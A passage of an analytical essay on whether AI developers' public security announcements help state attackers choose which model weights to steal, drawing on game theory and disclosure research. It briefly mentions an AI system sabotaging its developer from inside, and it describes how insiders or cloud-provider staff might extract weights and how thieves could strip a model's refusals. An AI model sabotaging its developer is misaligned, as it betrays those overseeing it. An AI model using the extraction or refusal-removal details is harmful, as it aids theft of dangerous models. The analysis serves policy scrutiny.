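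Lotz also reported that, under a new rule, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable models. An attacker that learned when such a model was finished would know that Anthropic would get no research benefit from it for two weeks, which would be of some interest to a rival in a close race. But the attacker could not learn the finish date from the rule itself.

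Outsiders had already heard much of this. Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) on 31 August, and Nolan (2026) reported the same week that the company had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. On 24 November, six days before the essay, an Anthropic spokesperson mentioned a pretraining delay to allow for more security. Amodei added the months and minimum length of the delay, and said explicitly that the company's security had fallen short of its own requirement. The Financial Times report on both companies' security, published four days later, was more useful to an attacker.

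The delay is also hard to interpret from outside. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the time on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably reveal it if the delay were a pretence. If readers who follow the company daily can't agree on how much the delay means, a foreign analyst may not be sure either.

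### Leaks, benchmarks and proofs

An announcement gives attackers little new information if the same facts have already leaked, as happened with Claude Mythos. In late March 2026, Anthropic accidentally left a draft announcement of the model publicly accessible, and the press reported its contents. The draft presented Mythos as a major advance on the company's earlier models and warned about its cybersecurity abilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 7 April, reported a "striking leap" on many benchmarks and supplied the detailed results. By then, the model's name, rank and most dangerous field had been public for almost two weeks.

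A leaked draft may also persuade an attacker more than a finished announcement does. The company had not yet decided to publish it, so a suspicious reader has less reason to think someone planted it. But such drafts are still advertising copy, and the writer of this one presumably expected customers to read it.

Benchmarks let outsiders check such language. The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index and found that Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend. Anyone can do this once somebody has tested a model and published the scores, and it identifies the kind of unusual jump that a patient attacker is waiting for. OpenAI tested Astra and published the results itself two days before release.

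Prices are a cruder guide because they reflect running costs and competition as well as ability, and a model that a company never sells has no price.

AI proofs reveal some of what unreleased models can do. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model had helped to produce hundreds of other mathematical results. A correct proof of a famous problem is what Jervis would call an index, because a company can't fake the ability behind it. Any foreign mathematician can check the proof and conclude that its author had access to an exceptional model.

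Such a proof gives an intelligence service a reason to take an interest in the company's research models, though a well-run service was probably interested already. It does not identify the weights, since the company may have trained dozens of versions and the one behind the proof may be a specialised experiment. It also gives no information about the model's skill at hacking or the company's security.

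On 24 November, Mills reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than those on sale, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. These people also described rapid advances in cybersecurity, AI research and other fields, and said that staff were discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only. None of this came from an activation announcement. After the report, a company that merely confirmed it had a stronger model in-house would have told an attacker almost nothing new.

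### Before and after release

Outsiders learn more about a model's value from an announcement when they can't yet use the model. Customers could test Opus 4's general ability on the day of the announcement, but they had to wait 27 days to test Astra's and will never be able to test Model 2's. The postponed model is an exception, because nobody, including Anthropic, had results to disclose.

When a developer hides some of a model's abilities from customers, the developer's test results remain informative after the model goes on sale. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of test requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. An ordinary customer therefore couldn't confirm the Critical rating by using the product, but a thief with the weights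 would have a good chance of removing the refusals.

A leak can eliminate the difference, as the leaked draft about Mythos did, and so can an informant among the staff who used Model 2 every day.

Even customers who can measure a model's abilities can't measure how well the company protects its weights, and an attacker who probes the defences risks discovery. Whether or not the model was on sale, it was therefore hard to learn elsewhere what share of staff worked in security, that OpenAI's migration was unfinished, or that Anthropic wanted a higher standard. In two of the four cases, Opus 4 and the postponed training run, such details were most of what a state could have learned. A company could leave them out and still announce that a model had reached a threshold.

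### What a threshold measures and what a state wants

Developers set thresholds by the harm a model could do, which may have little to do with what a state lacks and would therefore choose to steal. The weapons threshold behind ASL-3 was an example.

The Critical threshold for cybersecurity is a better match. Still, a state that keeps hundreds of unpublished software flaws in reserve would mainly gain speed and volume from Astra, rather than a wholly new ability. A state with a weak hacking service would gain more, if it could steal the model.

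The threshold for automated research ought to be the best guide for a government that wants to catch up in AI. A model that can do the work of a research team helps its owner build the next model, so the benefit of stealing it could outlast the model itself. The scores for Model 2 support this, since it stood out on a test of research ability but looked routine on a general index.

How much a thief could gain this way depends on its computing power, because it would have to run many copies of the model and then carry out the experiments they proposed. A country short of advanced chips could do less of both. Automated research at the company it robbed would also make the stolen copy obsolete sooner. The thief would benefit most if it had plenty of chips but was short of good researchers or ideas.

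Anthropic's threshold for automated research does not currently point to a particular model, however, because the company applies it to its models and its rate of progress as a whole. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company's best tests of research tasks have saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the maximum for the results to distinguish one from another. Outsiders have some assurance that Anthropic's judgement about the threshold is more than marketing, since METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the automated-research section of the company's February report.

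*AI hallucinating misleading information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the August risk report described abilities growing faster than linearly, but not yet a doubling in the pace of progress. In November, Anthropic reported that it had met the threshold, although Mythos 5.2 had not. An attacker could reasonably infer that the important models were unreleased or still to come, and that Anthropic as a whole had become a more valuable target. The attacker would know it was time to invest in access, but would still need an informant, a leak or a disclosure like the one about Model 2 to know which weights to take.

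| Disclosure | The model and its value | Defences | Timing | Already public | New to an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Named; possible help with weapons for people with basic training | More than 100 controls; 5.2% of staff; some parts unfinished | Protections in force on the day of release | Planned controls; exclusion of state attackers; general ability, from the same day | State of the defences; little about value to a state |
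| Astra, August and September 2026 | Named before release; Critical in cybersecurity, with test results | Stricter controls only partly in place | First post 27 days before release; work on later versions under way | Hugging Face incident; slower testing | Rating, results and unfinished migration |
| Model 2, August 2026 | Label only; stronger than Mythos 5, especially on a test of replacing researchers | Lapses in monitoring | In use by mid-July; no release planned | February account of weight security; the three break-ins | The model's existence, rank and heavy internal use |
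| Postponed training run, November 2026 | Next generation, unnamed; no abilities claimed | Below the standard the company wanted | Pretraining moved from November to January | A delay for security, mentioned six days earlier | Dates, and the admission about the standard |

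## Whether visible security attracts or deters attackers

Even if an attacker learns something new from an announcement, it does no harm unless it changes what the attacker does. Economists and political scientists have spent two decades modelling how attackers respond to what they learn about defences, mostly with terrorism in mind. In some of their models the defender does better by showing its defences, and in others by hiding them, depending largely on what the attacker doesn't know.

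### A guard that gives away the weak site

Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, models a government that divides a security budget among several sites before a terrorist group picks one to attack. The government knows how vulnerable each site is. The group doesn't, but it can see where the money goes. This is a signalling game, meaning one player's moves can reveal what that player knows. Spending more on a very vulnerable site reduces the expected loss if the group attacks it. But the group may infer from the spending that the site is vulnerable, which makes an attack there more likely.

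A hypothetical example shows how the spending can backfire. Suppose two sites are equally valuable. Everyone knows that an attack on site B would succeed 50% of the time. An attack on site A would succeed 60% of the time if A is weak and 25% if it is sturdy, and the group thinks the two are equally likely. The government can lower the chance of success by five percentage points at one site.

| Government's policy | If site A is weak | If site A is sturdy |
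|---|---|---|
| Spend on A only when A is weak | The group attacks A and succeeds 55% of the time | The group attacks B and succeeds 45% of the time |
| Always spend on B | The group attacks B and succeeds 45% of the time | The group attacks B and succeeds 45% of the time |

Under the first policy, the group infers from the spending on A that A is weak, and A remains the easier target afterwards. Under the second, the group learns nothing about A, so it estimates its chance of success there at 42.5%, the average of 60% and 25%, and prefers B. The government therefore does better by not spending on its weakest site.

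Powell found that secrecy generally matters more than vulnerability when an extra dollar does no more good at a weak site than at a sturdy one. The defender then pools, meaning it spends the same way however vulnerable the sites are. Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010), in *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game*, interpret this as a form of secrecy, although the attacker can see the spending. The result may reverse if weak sites are easier to improve. If a cheap lock cut the risk at a weak site from 60% to 10%, the defender might do best to fit it, even if the attacker could infer that the site was weak.

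A thief of model weights is mainly unsure about a model's value, whereas Powell's attacker is unsure about vulnerability, but both can draw inferences from visible security in much the same way. A developer's strictest protections probably work about as well for an ordinary model as for a decisive one, since the weights of both are large files on similar machines. That resembles the condition under which Powell's defender pools, though Powell proved the result only for hidden vulnerability.

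### A defender that gains by showing its guards

Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007), in *Choosing What to Protect*, gave nearly the opposite advice from a similar starting point. Their model also has one defender, who divides resources among several locations, and one attacker, who then chooses where to strike. But here the attacker knows how much each location is worth to the defender and sees exactly how well it is protected. The defender doesn't know how much each location is worth to the attacker, who may value them differently.

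*Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005), an earlier summary of the same research, models how an attacker chooses a location. If success at location *i* is worth *aᵢ* to the attacker and an attack there succeeds with probability *pᵢ*, the attacker picks the location where *aᵢ* × *pᵢ* is highest. The defender controls only the probabilities. Lowering one makes that location safer and pushes the attacker towards the others.

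Suppose a defender values a bridge at 100 and a monument at 10, while an attacker would gain 50 from a successful attack on the bridge and 30 from one on the monument. Guards cut the chance of a successful attack on the bridge from 100% to 50%. An attacker that sees them expects 25 from the bridge and 30 from the monument, so it attacks the monument and the defender loses 10. An attacker that can't see them will attack the bridge unless it is more than 80% sure the bridge is guarded. If it attacks the bridge, the defender expects to lose 50 even with the guards in place.

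The general argument for openness is that a defender whose choices are visible can still choose the allocation that would have been best in secret, but can also choose a different one if that would steer the attacker somewhere less damaging. The defender may even deter the attack completely if attacking has a cost. Bier adds such a cost, *K*, and the attacker does not attack unless some *aᵢ* × *pᵢ* exceeds it. *K* can include the resources the attack would use up, the expected retaliation, and what the attacker could have gained by attacking someone else.

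This argument depends on the attacker already knowing what each location is worth. Bier says the model leaves out attackers who try to infer value from the defences. A defender facing such an attacker might want to hide its investments, or to mislead the attacker by protecting things it doesn't care about. The model also leaves out attackers who enjoy the challenge of breaking into well-defended places. For them, stronger protection can make a target more attractive even if they learn nothing about its contents.

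Secrecy can also help when protection can't be divided among all the targets. Bier gives the example of armed air marshals. If every flight could carry a fraction of a marshal, disclosing them all might be best. When there are too few marshals for every flight, each one protects more flights if attackers don't know which flights have one.

### Secrecy when the attacker doesn't know the defender

Zhuang and Bier (2010), in *Reasons for Secrecy and Deception in Homeland‐Security Resource Allocation*, brought together the game-theoretic work on why a defender might prefer secrecy or deception. In their own models, the most important factor is whether the defender has private information. Zhuang and Bier (2011), in *Secrecy and Deception at Equilibrium, with Applications to Anti-Terrorism Resource Allocation*, considered a defender that could disclose its defences truthfully, lie about them or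 say nothing. Zhuang and colleagues report that, in this line of work, truthful disclosure is at least as good as secrecy if the attacker knows the defender's costs, values and effectiveness. If the attacker doesn't know them, secrecy or deception can be strictly better, even when telling the truth would cost nothing extra.

Zhuang and colleagues extended this to a game of several periods. The defender is one of two types, and only the defender knows which. The types may differ in the value of the target or in how effective the defences are. In each period the defender either pays for short-term protection such as patrols or invests in lasting defences, and it can reveal its choice, conceal it or lie about it. The attacker then attacks or waits. If it attacks, it learns from the outcome as well as from the defender's signal.

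The chance that an attack succeeds is 1 / (1 + *e*), where *e* is the strength of the defence. Suppose patrols give a strength of 1.5 in any year, which holds the attacker's chance at 40%. Suppose also that lasting defences give a strength of 1 in their first year, and that 90% of this carries over to the following year. A defender that invests in lasting defences every year is less safe than one using patrols in the first year, when the attacker's chance is 50%. After that, the old and new investments add up to 1.9, and the chance falls to 34%.

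Now suppose success is worth 200 to the attacker and an attempt costs 95. An attacker that knows the defender chose investment expects to win 100 in the first year, so it attacks. One that knows the defender chose patrols expects to win 80 and stays away. If the defender says nothing and the attacker thinks the two choices are equally likely, it expects to win 90 and also stays away. Silence therefore protects a defender that has invested while it is still weak in the first year, but only because the attacker can't deduce the choice, as it might if it knew the defender's circumstances.

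Silence doesn't suit every defender. If the attacker thinks there is a 90% chance that the defender is in its weak year, it expects 98 and attacks. A defender with patrols would then want to prove that it has them. *Risks and Benefits of Signaling Information System Characteristics to Strategic Attackers* (Cremonini and Nizovtsev, 2009) makes this point about computer systems. Attackers who want money tend to prefer weaker targets, so a well-protected organisation can send them elsewhere by showing evidence of its protection.

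How long a defender can benefit from secrecy or deception depends on what the attacker sees later. In one version of the game, the attacker observes each year's investment at the start of the next year, so secrecy or deception helps for at most one year. The benefit can last longer when the investment can stay hidden. Zhuang and colleagues could not solve the full model with algebra, so they found these equilibria by simulating special cases on a computer. Their examples show that secrecy can be the best choice, but not how often it is.

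Later research has not found either secrecy or public commitment to be better in general. *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games* examines a defender that disguises some of its resources and one that publicly commits to a plan, and finds that each has advantages under different payoffs.

### One developer with several generations of model

An AI developer's situation matches parts of each model. Bier assumes that the attacker can strike only once, perhaps because an attempt would use up its resources or expose it. This fits the thief who saves hidden access for the right AI model. It is also realistic to assume that attacker and defender value targets differently, because a government that wants help with AI research may pass over the AI model whose loss would most worry a weapons expert.

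How much an attacker knows about a model's value varies between announcements. Customers could measure Claude Opus 4's general ability at once, so Bier's assumption of an informed attacker is roughly right in that case, and showing good defences might have helped. The case for secrecy is stronger for Model 2, and for Astra before its release, because the developer knew something about the model's value that the attacker wanted to learn.

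Bier also assumes that the attacker sees all defences perfectly, and calls this cautious but perhaps reasonable for expensive building work. The assumption fits access controls inside a data centre poorly, because outsiders generally learn about those from announcements, leaks or spies. Without those sources, an attacker has to guess how strong the defences are.

In both Powell's and Bier's models, strengthening one site doesn't change the security of the others. A developer's models often share staff, networks and storage, so tighter control over one set of weights may protect the rest too. To the extent that it does, an upgrade can't redirect a thief from one model generation to another, though it can still make the company less worth attacking. Some protections aren't shared, since Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 but not to Sonnet 4.

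The unfinished security work that OpenAI disclosed around Astra resembles the weak first year in the multi-period game. The game implies that OpenAI would have done better to describe the improvements after finishing them, unless an attacker needed more time to prepare than the move would take.

None of these models includes a thief who waits for a better target. In Powell's and Bier's models, all the sites exist at once, while the game with several periods has one target whose type never changes. AI models arrive in sequence and become more valuable, so the attacker has to weigh stealing today's model against waiting for one that doesn't exist yet. The example with three generations included this waiting, but fixed the developer's behaviour in advance. In a complete model, both sides could adapt, and a developer that expects thieves to wait for announcements might well start making them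 for ordinary AI models too.

### Attackers who can practise

The lawyer Peter Swire examined the same disagreement in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004). He compared the computer security experts' maxim that "there is no security through obscurity" with the Second World War slogan "loose lips sink ships." He argued that which one is right depends on how much a disclosure helps attackers, by telling them about a weakness they would have missed, and how much it helps defenders, by showing them what to fix or alerting more of them.

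| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure helps attackers little | Public domain | Open source |
| Disclosure helps attackers a lot | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

Openness works for open-source software because many strangers can find faults and many users need to hear about the repairs. Few strangers would help a military base. Its commanders know who their own people are and can order them to improve the defences, so publishing the plans mostly helps the enemy.

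The security of model weights looks more like the base. The developer's own staff and suppliers have to fix any weaknesses, and the developer can tell them privately. A detailed public account of unfinished controls may bring in a few useful suggestions, but it mainly helps someone planning to break in. This reasoning applies less easily to news that a model has become dangerous. If a model can find flaws in well-defended systems, everyone who runs such systems has a reason to prepare, and the developer can't warn them all privately because it doesn't know who they all are. In Swire's terms, that part of an announcement may be information sharing, which can greatly help both attackers and defenders.

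Swire also distinguishes between first and repeated attacks. A hidden trap works well against an enemy who has never met it, but badly against one who can easily probe the defence many times and learn from each failure. Hackers can do this with firewalls, encryption and software sold to millions of people, so Swire expected secrecy to be less useful for much of computer security.

The security specialist Dave Aitel objected that attackers can always practise, since anyone with one copy of a program can run it as often as they like. In their exchange, which Aitel continued in *Security & Obscurity* (2004), Swire replied that this argument fails when the program runs on someone else's system and the attacker lacks continuous access.

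An attacker can study only some of the defences around a developer's weights in advance. A foreign service can buy the same commercial software that the developer uses and search it privately for flaws. It can't buy the developer's internal approval system or its limits on outgoing data, and testing them in place risks discovery. A developer therefore loses more by describing an unusual defence than a common one. Anthropic's replacement of other companies' software with its own code should increase the share of defences that attackers haven't seen before, at least if the new code is no worse than the old.

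### Thieves who could not tell which cars had trackers

Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, studied what happens when criminals know that a defence exists but can't see who has it. They looked at Lojack, a small radio transmitter hidden inside a car. After the owner reports a theft, the police can activate it and follow the signal. Nothing on the outside of the car shows that it has one.

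The economists compared car theft in American cities as Lojack arrived in some markets and not in others. Theft fell sharply where Lojack became available. They estimated that in central cities, every three cars with Lojack prevented about one theft a year. Other kinds of crime did not change appreciably, so thieves do not seem to have switched to burglary. The owners who paid for the device received less than a tenth of the total benefit, because thieves couldn't tell which cars had it and so stole fewer of the cars without it too.

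This is good evidence that attackers respond to what they know about defences. It also supports the idea behind pooling, since protected and unprotected cars looked the same and both became safer. A visible steering-wheel lock might only have sent the thief to the next car.

But a car thief loses almost nothing by giving up a particular car, because there are thousands of others. Prison is also a serious risk for the thief, while intelligence officers who work from their own country are mostly beyond the reach of arrest. Because the transmitter was hidden, it gave thieves no clue to a car's value. The study therefore provides a good deal of evidence about deterrence, but none about whether an attacker would treat heavier protection as a sign of something worth stealing.

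### Hackers who knew there might be decoys

The Tularosa experiments came closer to the case of an attacker with only one target. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter et al., 2021) analyses how more than 130 professional red teamers behaved in them, each working on a test network. Red teamers are hackers whom organisations hire to break into their systems and find the weaknesses.

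The experimenters independently varied whether the network contained decoys, which are fake machines meant to waste an intruder's time, and whether they told participants beforehand that deception might be present. They then compared how far each of the four resulting groups advanced, including one that had no decoys and no warning. Decoys hindered the attackers most when the attackers also knew that deception was in use.

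The warning about decoys seems to have made them more disruptive rather than helping hackers watch for them, perhaps because participants had to doubt the real machines as well. This is a reason for developers to say that some defence exists without saying where it is. The effect did not depend on driving participants away, since they had no easier network to attack.

A state service could spend more time than these participants, perhaps months, working out which machines are real. The experiment also covered only what happens once an attacker is inside. Participants were assigned their target, so it could not show whether information about defences affects which target an attacker chooses or when it strikes.

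### Attacks before and after software flaws became public

Attackers can use a software flaw as soon as it is published, and records of real attacks show how they respond. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) used data from 11 million computers running Symantec security products to find zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before the public knows about it. The researchers identified malicious files that exploited publicly known flaws, then searched download records for the first appearance of each file. They counted a zero-day attack if any of the files had reached a computer before the flaw became public.

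A study of 11 million computers found 18 flaws that attackers had used between 2008 and 2011, before the flaws were disclosed. Eleven had not previously been known to be zero-days. The attacks lasted 312 days on average before the flaw became public, and one lasted 30 months. Fifteen of the flaws were each used against fewer than 1,000 of the computers.

Criminals evidently follow disclosures of flaws like these closely. After disclosure, the number of malicious files exploiting these flaws rose by between 183 and 85,000 a day, depending on the flaw. Some of the new files may have been repackaged old ones, but Bilge and Dumitras doubted that repackaging could explain so large an increase. Of the flaws in their wider data for the same years, 42% had exploits in the field within 30 days of disclosure.

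The increase is better evidence about ordinary criminals than about states. Before disclosure, only a few attackers knew about the flaw, and they mostly used it sparingly. Some of these early attacks, such as the Stuxnet worm aimed at industrial control systems, were the kind that well-resourced intelligence services carry out. Publication alerted many more attackers to the flaw, but it also started repairs. A state that was already using the flaw gained nothing from the news and could soon lose its access.

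A second study, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared attacks on flaws disclosed fully to the public with attacks on flaws disclosed through more limited channels. Full disclosure brought attacks earlier, spread them to more of the target population and raised the risk of a first attack after the report, but it did not change the total volume of attacks. The effect was larger when many flaws were disclosed at once, which suggests that attackers may prefer periods when defenders are overloaded.

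This is the best evidence here that public information affects when attackers strike. The finding about busy periods raises some concern about announcing a large security migration before staff have finished it. But an activation announcement probably affects timing much less than the disclosure of a flaw, because a disclosure gives attackers something close to a method, while an announcement indicates only that a model may be worth attacking.

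### When the attacker wants something particular

A criminal who meets a strong defence can look for a weaker victim. Researchers call this displacement, and Bier notes that those studying transnational terrorism have observed it. Some displacement helps the public because attackers turn to targets where they do less damage, but some only moves the damage to someone else. Bier gives the example of better screening at the US Postal Service, which may have shifted risk to private carriers such as Federal Express.

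A state that wants the most capable AI model usually has only a few alternatives. It can target another leading developer, steal an older model from the same one, or recruit an employee instead of breaking in through the network. It can also use distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of the one it wants. Visible security improvements at one company may therefore lead the state to target a rival whose models are almost as good. The first company would be safer, but a successful theft might do nearly as much harm.

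Bier's model predicts that separate defenders will spend too much in this situation, because each benefits when an attack moves to another. That prediction fits AI developers poorly, because a theft from any of them could hurt them all by helping a foreign competitor or releasing a dangerous model. Each developer pays the full cost of its own security but would bear only part of the loss if its model were stolen. With security at or below the level meant to stop criminal groups, underinvestment seems the more pressing problem.

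Deterrence remains possible if the state has a better use for its effort. In Bier's terms, an announcement can lower the expected gain by showing that theft will probably fail, or raise *K* by showing that the company will probably detect an attempt. An intelligence service that would lose years of hidden access if detected cares about both. But neither effect necessarily grows steadily as protection increases. When *K* is already high, few attackers would come anyway, so extra protection deters almost nobody. A modest rise in *K* also makes little difference when the prize is very large, as a decisive model might be.

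Threatening retaliation is a separate way to make an attack less attractive. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, modelled a defender that can signal its ability to retaliate but can't always tell who attacked it. In some outcomes the signals deter the attacker, but in another the defender gains from signals that invite more attacks. An AI company can't threaten a foreign government with much, so this deterrence would have to come from the company's own government.

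Whether an announcement deters attackers also depends on its wording. Cremonini and Nizovtsev's well-protected target drives attackers away by signalling that an attack would be wasted effort. Anthropic signalled roughly this to criminal groups when it activated ASL-3, but it also indicated that the standard did not aim to stop state services. The announcement may therefore have diverted some criminals, but it gave states little reason to go elsewhere.

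The experiments and attack records provide evidence on how attackers respond to information about defences or weaknesses, but not on whether they take stronger protection as a sign of a more valuable target. Military doctrine and game theory support that inference, but none of these studies measures how much weight real attackers give it.

### Attacks on AI companies

There is little direct evidence about AI companies. Outsiders had gained access to Claude Mythos by April 2026, the month of its formal announcement, which fits The Verge's complaint about Anthropic's publicity. The timing also fits other explanations, because the draft had leaked in March and a model that few people may use is tempting to anyone who likes a challenge. Bier's model did not include attackers who value a target more because it is hard to reach.

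Unauthorised use of a model is also different from theft of its weights. The episode suggests that publicity can attract curious or ambitious outsiders, but it doesn't show that a government changed its plans.

The Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation that the NSA, CISA and the FBI described. But the distillation requests began months before Anthropic first activated ASL-3, so that announcement can't have prompted them. The companies also used models from more than one developer, which suggests they were interested in strong models generally rather than in one developer's safety label.

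Distillers might still have moved towards particular models after an announcement. Testing this would require comparing requests for each model before and after it. The results would be hard to interpret for Opus 4, which went on sale the day Anthropic activated the protections, because distillers would want a new and better model whether or not it carried the label. Distillers also pay for a model's answers and lose little if they choose badly, so they don't need to pick the right target the first time, unlike a thief of weights, who might have only one attempt.

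Nobody has publicly traced an attempt to steal a model's weights to an announcement that higher safeguards had been activated. In 2024, RAND counted one or two irreversible leaks of leading models, which happened before any such announcement.

The absence of public cases is weak evidence that announcements are harmless. Suppose that states make a serious attempt to steal weights from these companies once every two years, that announcements double this rate, and that one attempt in ten becomes public. Over a year and a half, the chance of at least one public case would be about 14% with the effect and 7% without it, so seeing none is likely either way. The true figures are unknown, but if most state operations stay secret, as the experts RAND interviewed believed, even a large effect would be hard to detect in a public record this short.

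The developers have better evidence. Astra offers the cleanest comparison because OpenAI named the model and its likely rating weeks before anyone could buy it. If recorded attempts to reach OpenAI's weights rose in those weeks, the release of a new product can't have been the cause, but the stricter monitoring introduced at the same time would also have caught more attempts. OpenAI could distinguish a real increase from better detection by checking its older logs for attempts that the new monitoring would have flagged.

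## What the public gains from being told

Anthropic has said it hoped its published safety policy would push its staff to finish safeguards on time, encourage other companies to adopt similar policies, and help companies and governments agree on how dangerous AI had become. In February 2026, it judged that the first two hopes had largely come true and that the third mostly had not. Publishing the policy also lets outsiders check whether the company does what it promised.

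A thief can't learn which model to take from the policy alone, but might from an activation announcement. Benefits that come from the policy alone therefore don't count in favor of the announcement.

### Checking a company's promises

The company does some of the checking itself. In October 2024, Anthropic listed the ways it had fallen short of its policy in the first year. For example, it finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic considered the effect of these lapses on safety minimal.

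Outsiders have found larger gaps. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. On the day Anthropic activated ASL-3, the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that it had not done so. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated, and the company later added that its current policy did define the thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied that the original promise had also covered tests to warn when a model was nearing those thresholds. He noted that Anthropic risks only its reputation if it breaks the policy. Even that risk depends on publicity, because without the announcement Lovely could not have known that the promise was due.

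Companies can also disclose failures that no outsider would have found, such as the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's misuse filters. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic later had a model scan everything people had typed during the gap, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Readers can now judge whether that review was thorough enough. Anthropic also admitted that before April 2026, a hostile person could probably have got a job with one of its contractors. Foreign intelligence services therefore learned about this way of getting access too, though apparently after Anthropic had closed it.

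### The insider rule of May 2025

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic changed a footnote in its policy. Until then, the ASL-3 security standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new footnote excluded all insiders working for a state and any other sophisticated insiders. "Sophisticated" referred to insiders' access to "systems that process model weights", not their skill.

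Anthropic called the change "a minor revision" in its public version history and gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. It said the danger at the weapons threshold came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. The few employees who might be able to steal the weights made little difference to that risk. At the lower AI-research threshold, the main danger was that an AI system would sabotage the company from inside, which doesn't require theft either.

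The day after the activation, critics on the forum LessWrong pointed out that nobody outside the company knew how many employees the exclusion covered. If "systems that process model weights" included every way of working with the weights except a tightly restricted interface, the exclusion could cover a large share of the technical staff.

The critics also doubted that Anthropic could exclude these employees from the standard and still keep out organised criminals, as the standard required. Hackers commonly take over employees' accounts, so if an employee could steal the weights, a gang with that employee's password might too. Anthropic partly addresses this by requiring a second person to approve access to the weights, so one stolen account would not be enough. But the critics were asking what the standard obliged Anthropic to do, regardless of the controls it happened to have.

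The critics rejected the company's reasons as well. A thief might steal the weights for an unrelated purpose and then let copies spread to people who would use them to make weapons. A model that could do a junior researcher's work could also speed up a less careful rival. And ASL-3 security had to be good enough for every model up to the next threshold, including models far more useful to a thief than Opus 4.

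The critics' most serious suspicion was about the timing. The policy required ASL-3 protections, or equivalent interim measures, as soon as Anthropic could not rule out that a model needed them. Anthropic lowered the security standard just before the launch, and it was unclear why it would do so if its security already met the old one. It might therefore have been in breach until 14 May. The critics acknowledged innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that were too costly to keep up, and said outsiders could not tell which explanation was true. They also thought the change mattered little for Opus 4 itself, and that most other companies had worse policies.

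No public evidence shows a breach, but a later account from inside the company suggests that the revision was not minor. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of the policy, described earlier confusion about what ASL-3 security required (Karnofsky, 2026). Some people believed it should stop even skilled technical employees with authorised access to the weights, which Karnofsky considered unrealistic in the time available. Others understood it as a lower standard that did not cover such employees. He thought Anthropic probably met the lower standard even without its limits on outgoing data. With the footnote, Anthropic therefore adopted the much easier of the two readings.

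The critics needed both the policy and the announcement to make their case. On its own, the policy's footnote could pass for a routine edit, but the announcement showed that Anthropic had changed the standard just before having to meet it. The critics didn't need to know how many security controls the company had or which ones were unfinished.

### The dispute over cloud providers

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made a more direct accusation in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. Anthropic had promised that ASL-3 security would withstand corporate espionage teams. But it runs its models in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so those companies' machines hold copies of the weights. Habryka argued that a competent team with physical access could probably extract the weights if a senior executive at one of those companies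 approved it, and that Anthropic was therefore probably in breach of its promise.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections everywhere it deployed its models, including in the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He couldn't discuss particular partners. Karnofsky answered instead that the 14 May change had put this kind of attack outside the standard. On that reading, a cloud provider's executives could count as sophisticated insiders.

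Habryka said that everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean people who worked at Anthropic. He estimated that Karnofsky's definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas readers of the policy would have expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. He said he had read the footnote as meaning authorised access to the weights themselves, and did not know why it referred to systems that process them. Under this narrower reading, the standard again required protection against many data-centre staff. Karnofsky's impression was that Anthropic was well protected against them, but Habryka still thought this unlikely.

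The practical danger may have been small. Habryka estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would think such a theft worth the risk within a year, and said he cared more about whether the policy meant anything. He had a good case on that point, since a senior person working on the policy could not explain its wording. Karnofsky said he would press for a clearer version.

The public policy let Habryka test what Anthropic's promise meant, but he could not check whether the company kept it because the evidence about the data centres was confidential. He had sent Anthropic roughly the same report one or two months before posting it, but outsiders learned how the company interpreted its own rule only after he made the report public. The discussion also described how someone with physical access might get the weights and which provider was thought to have the weakest security.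 A capable intelligence service probably knew this already, but a less capable one may not have.

### Pressure inside the company

A company that has publicly promised a safeguard will be embarrassed if it fails to deliver. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of policies containing such promises in 2023, says creating this pressure was their first purpose. The pressure works even if the company can break its promise, as long as its managers want to avoid the embarrassment.

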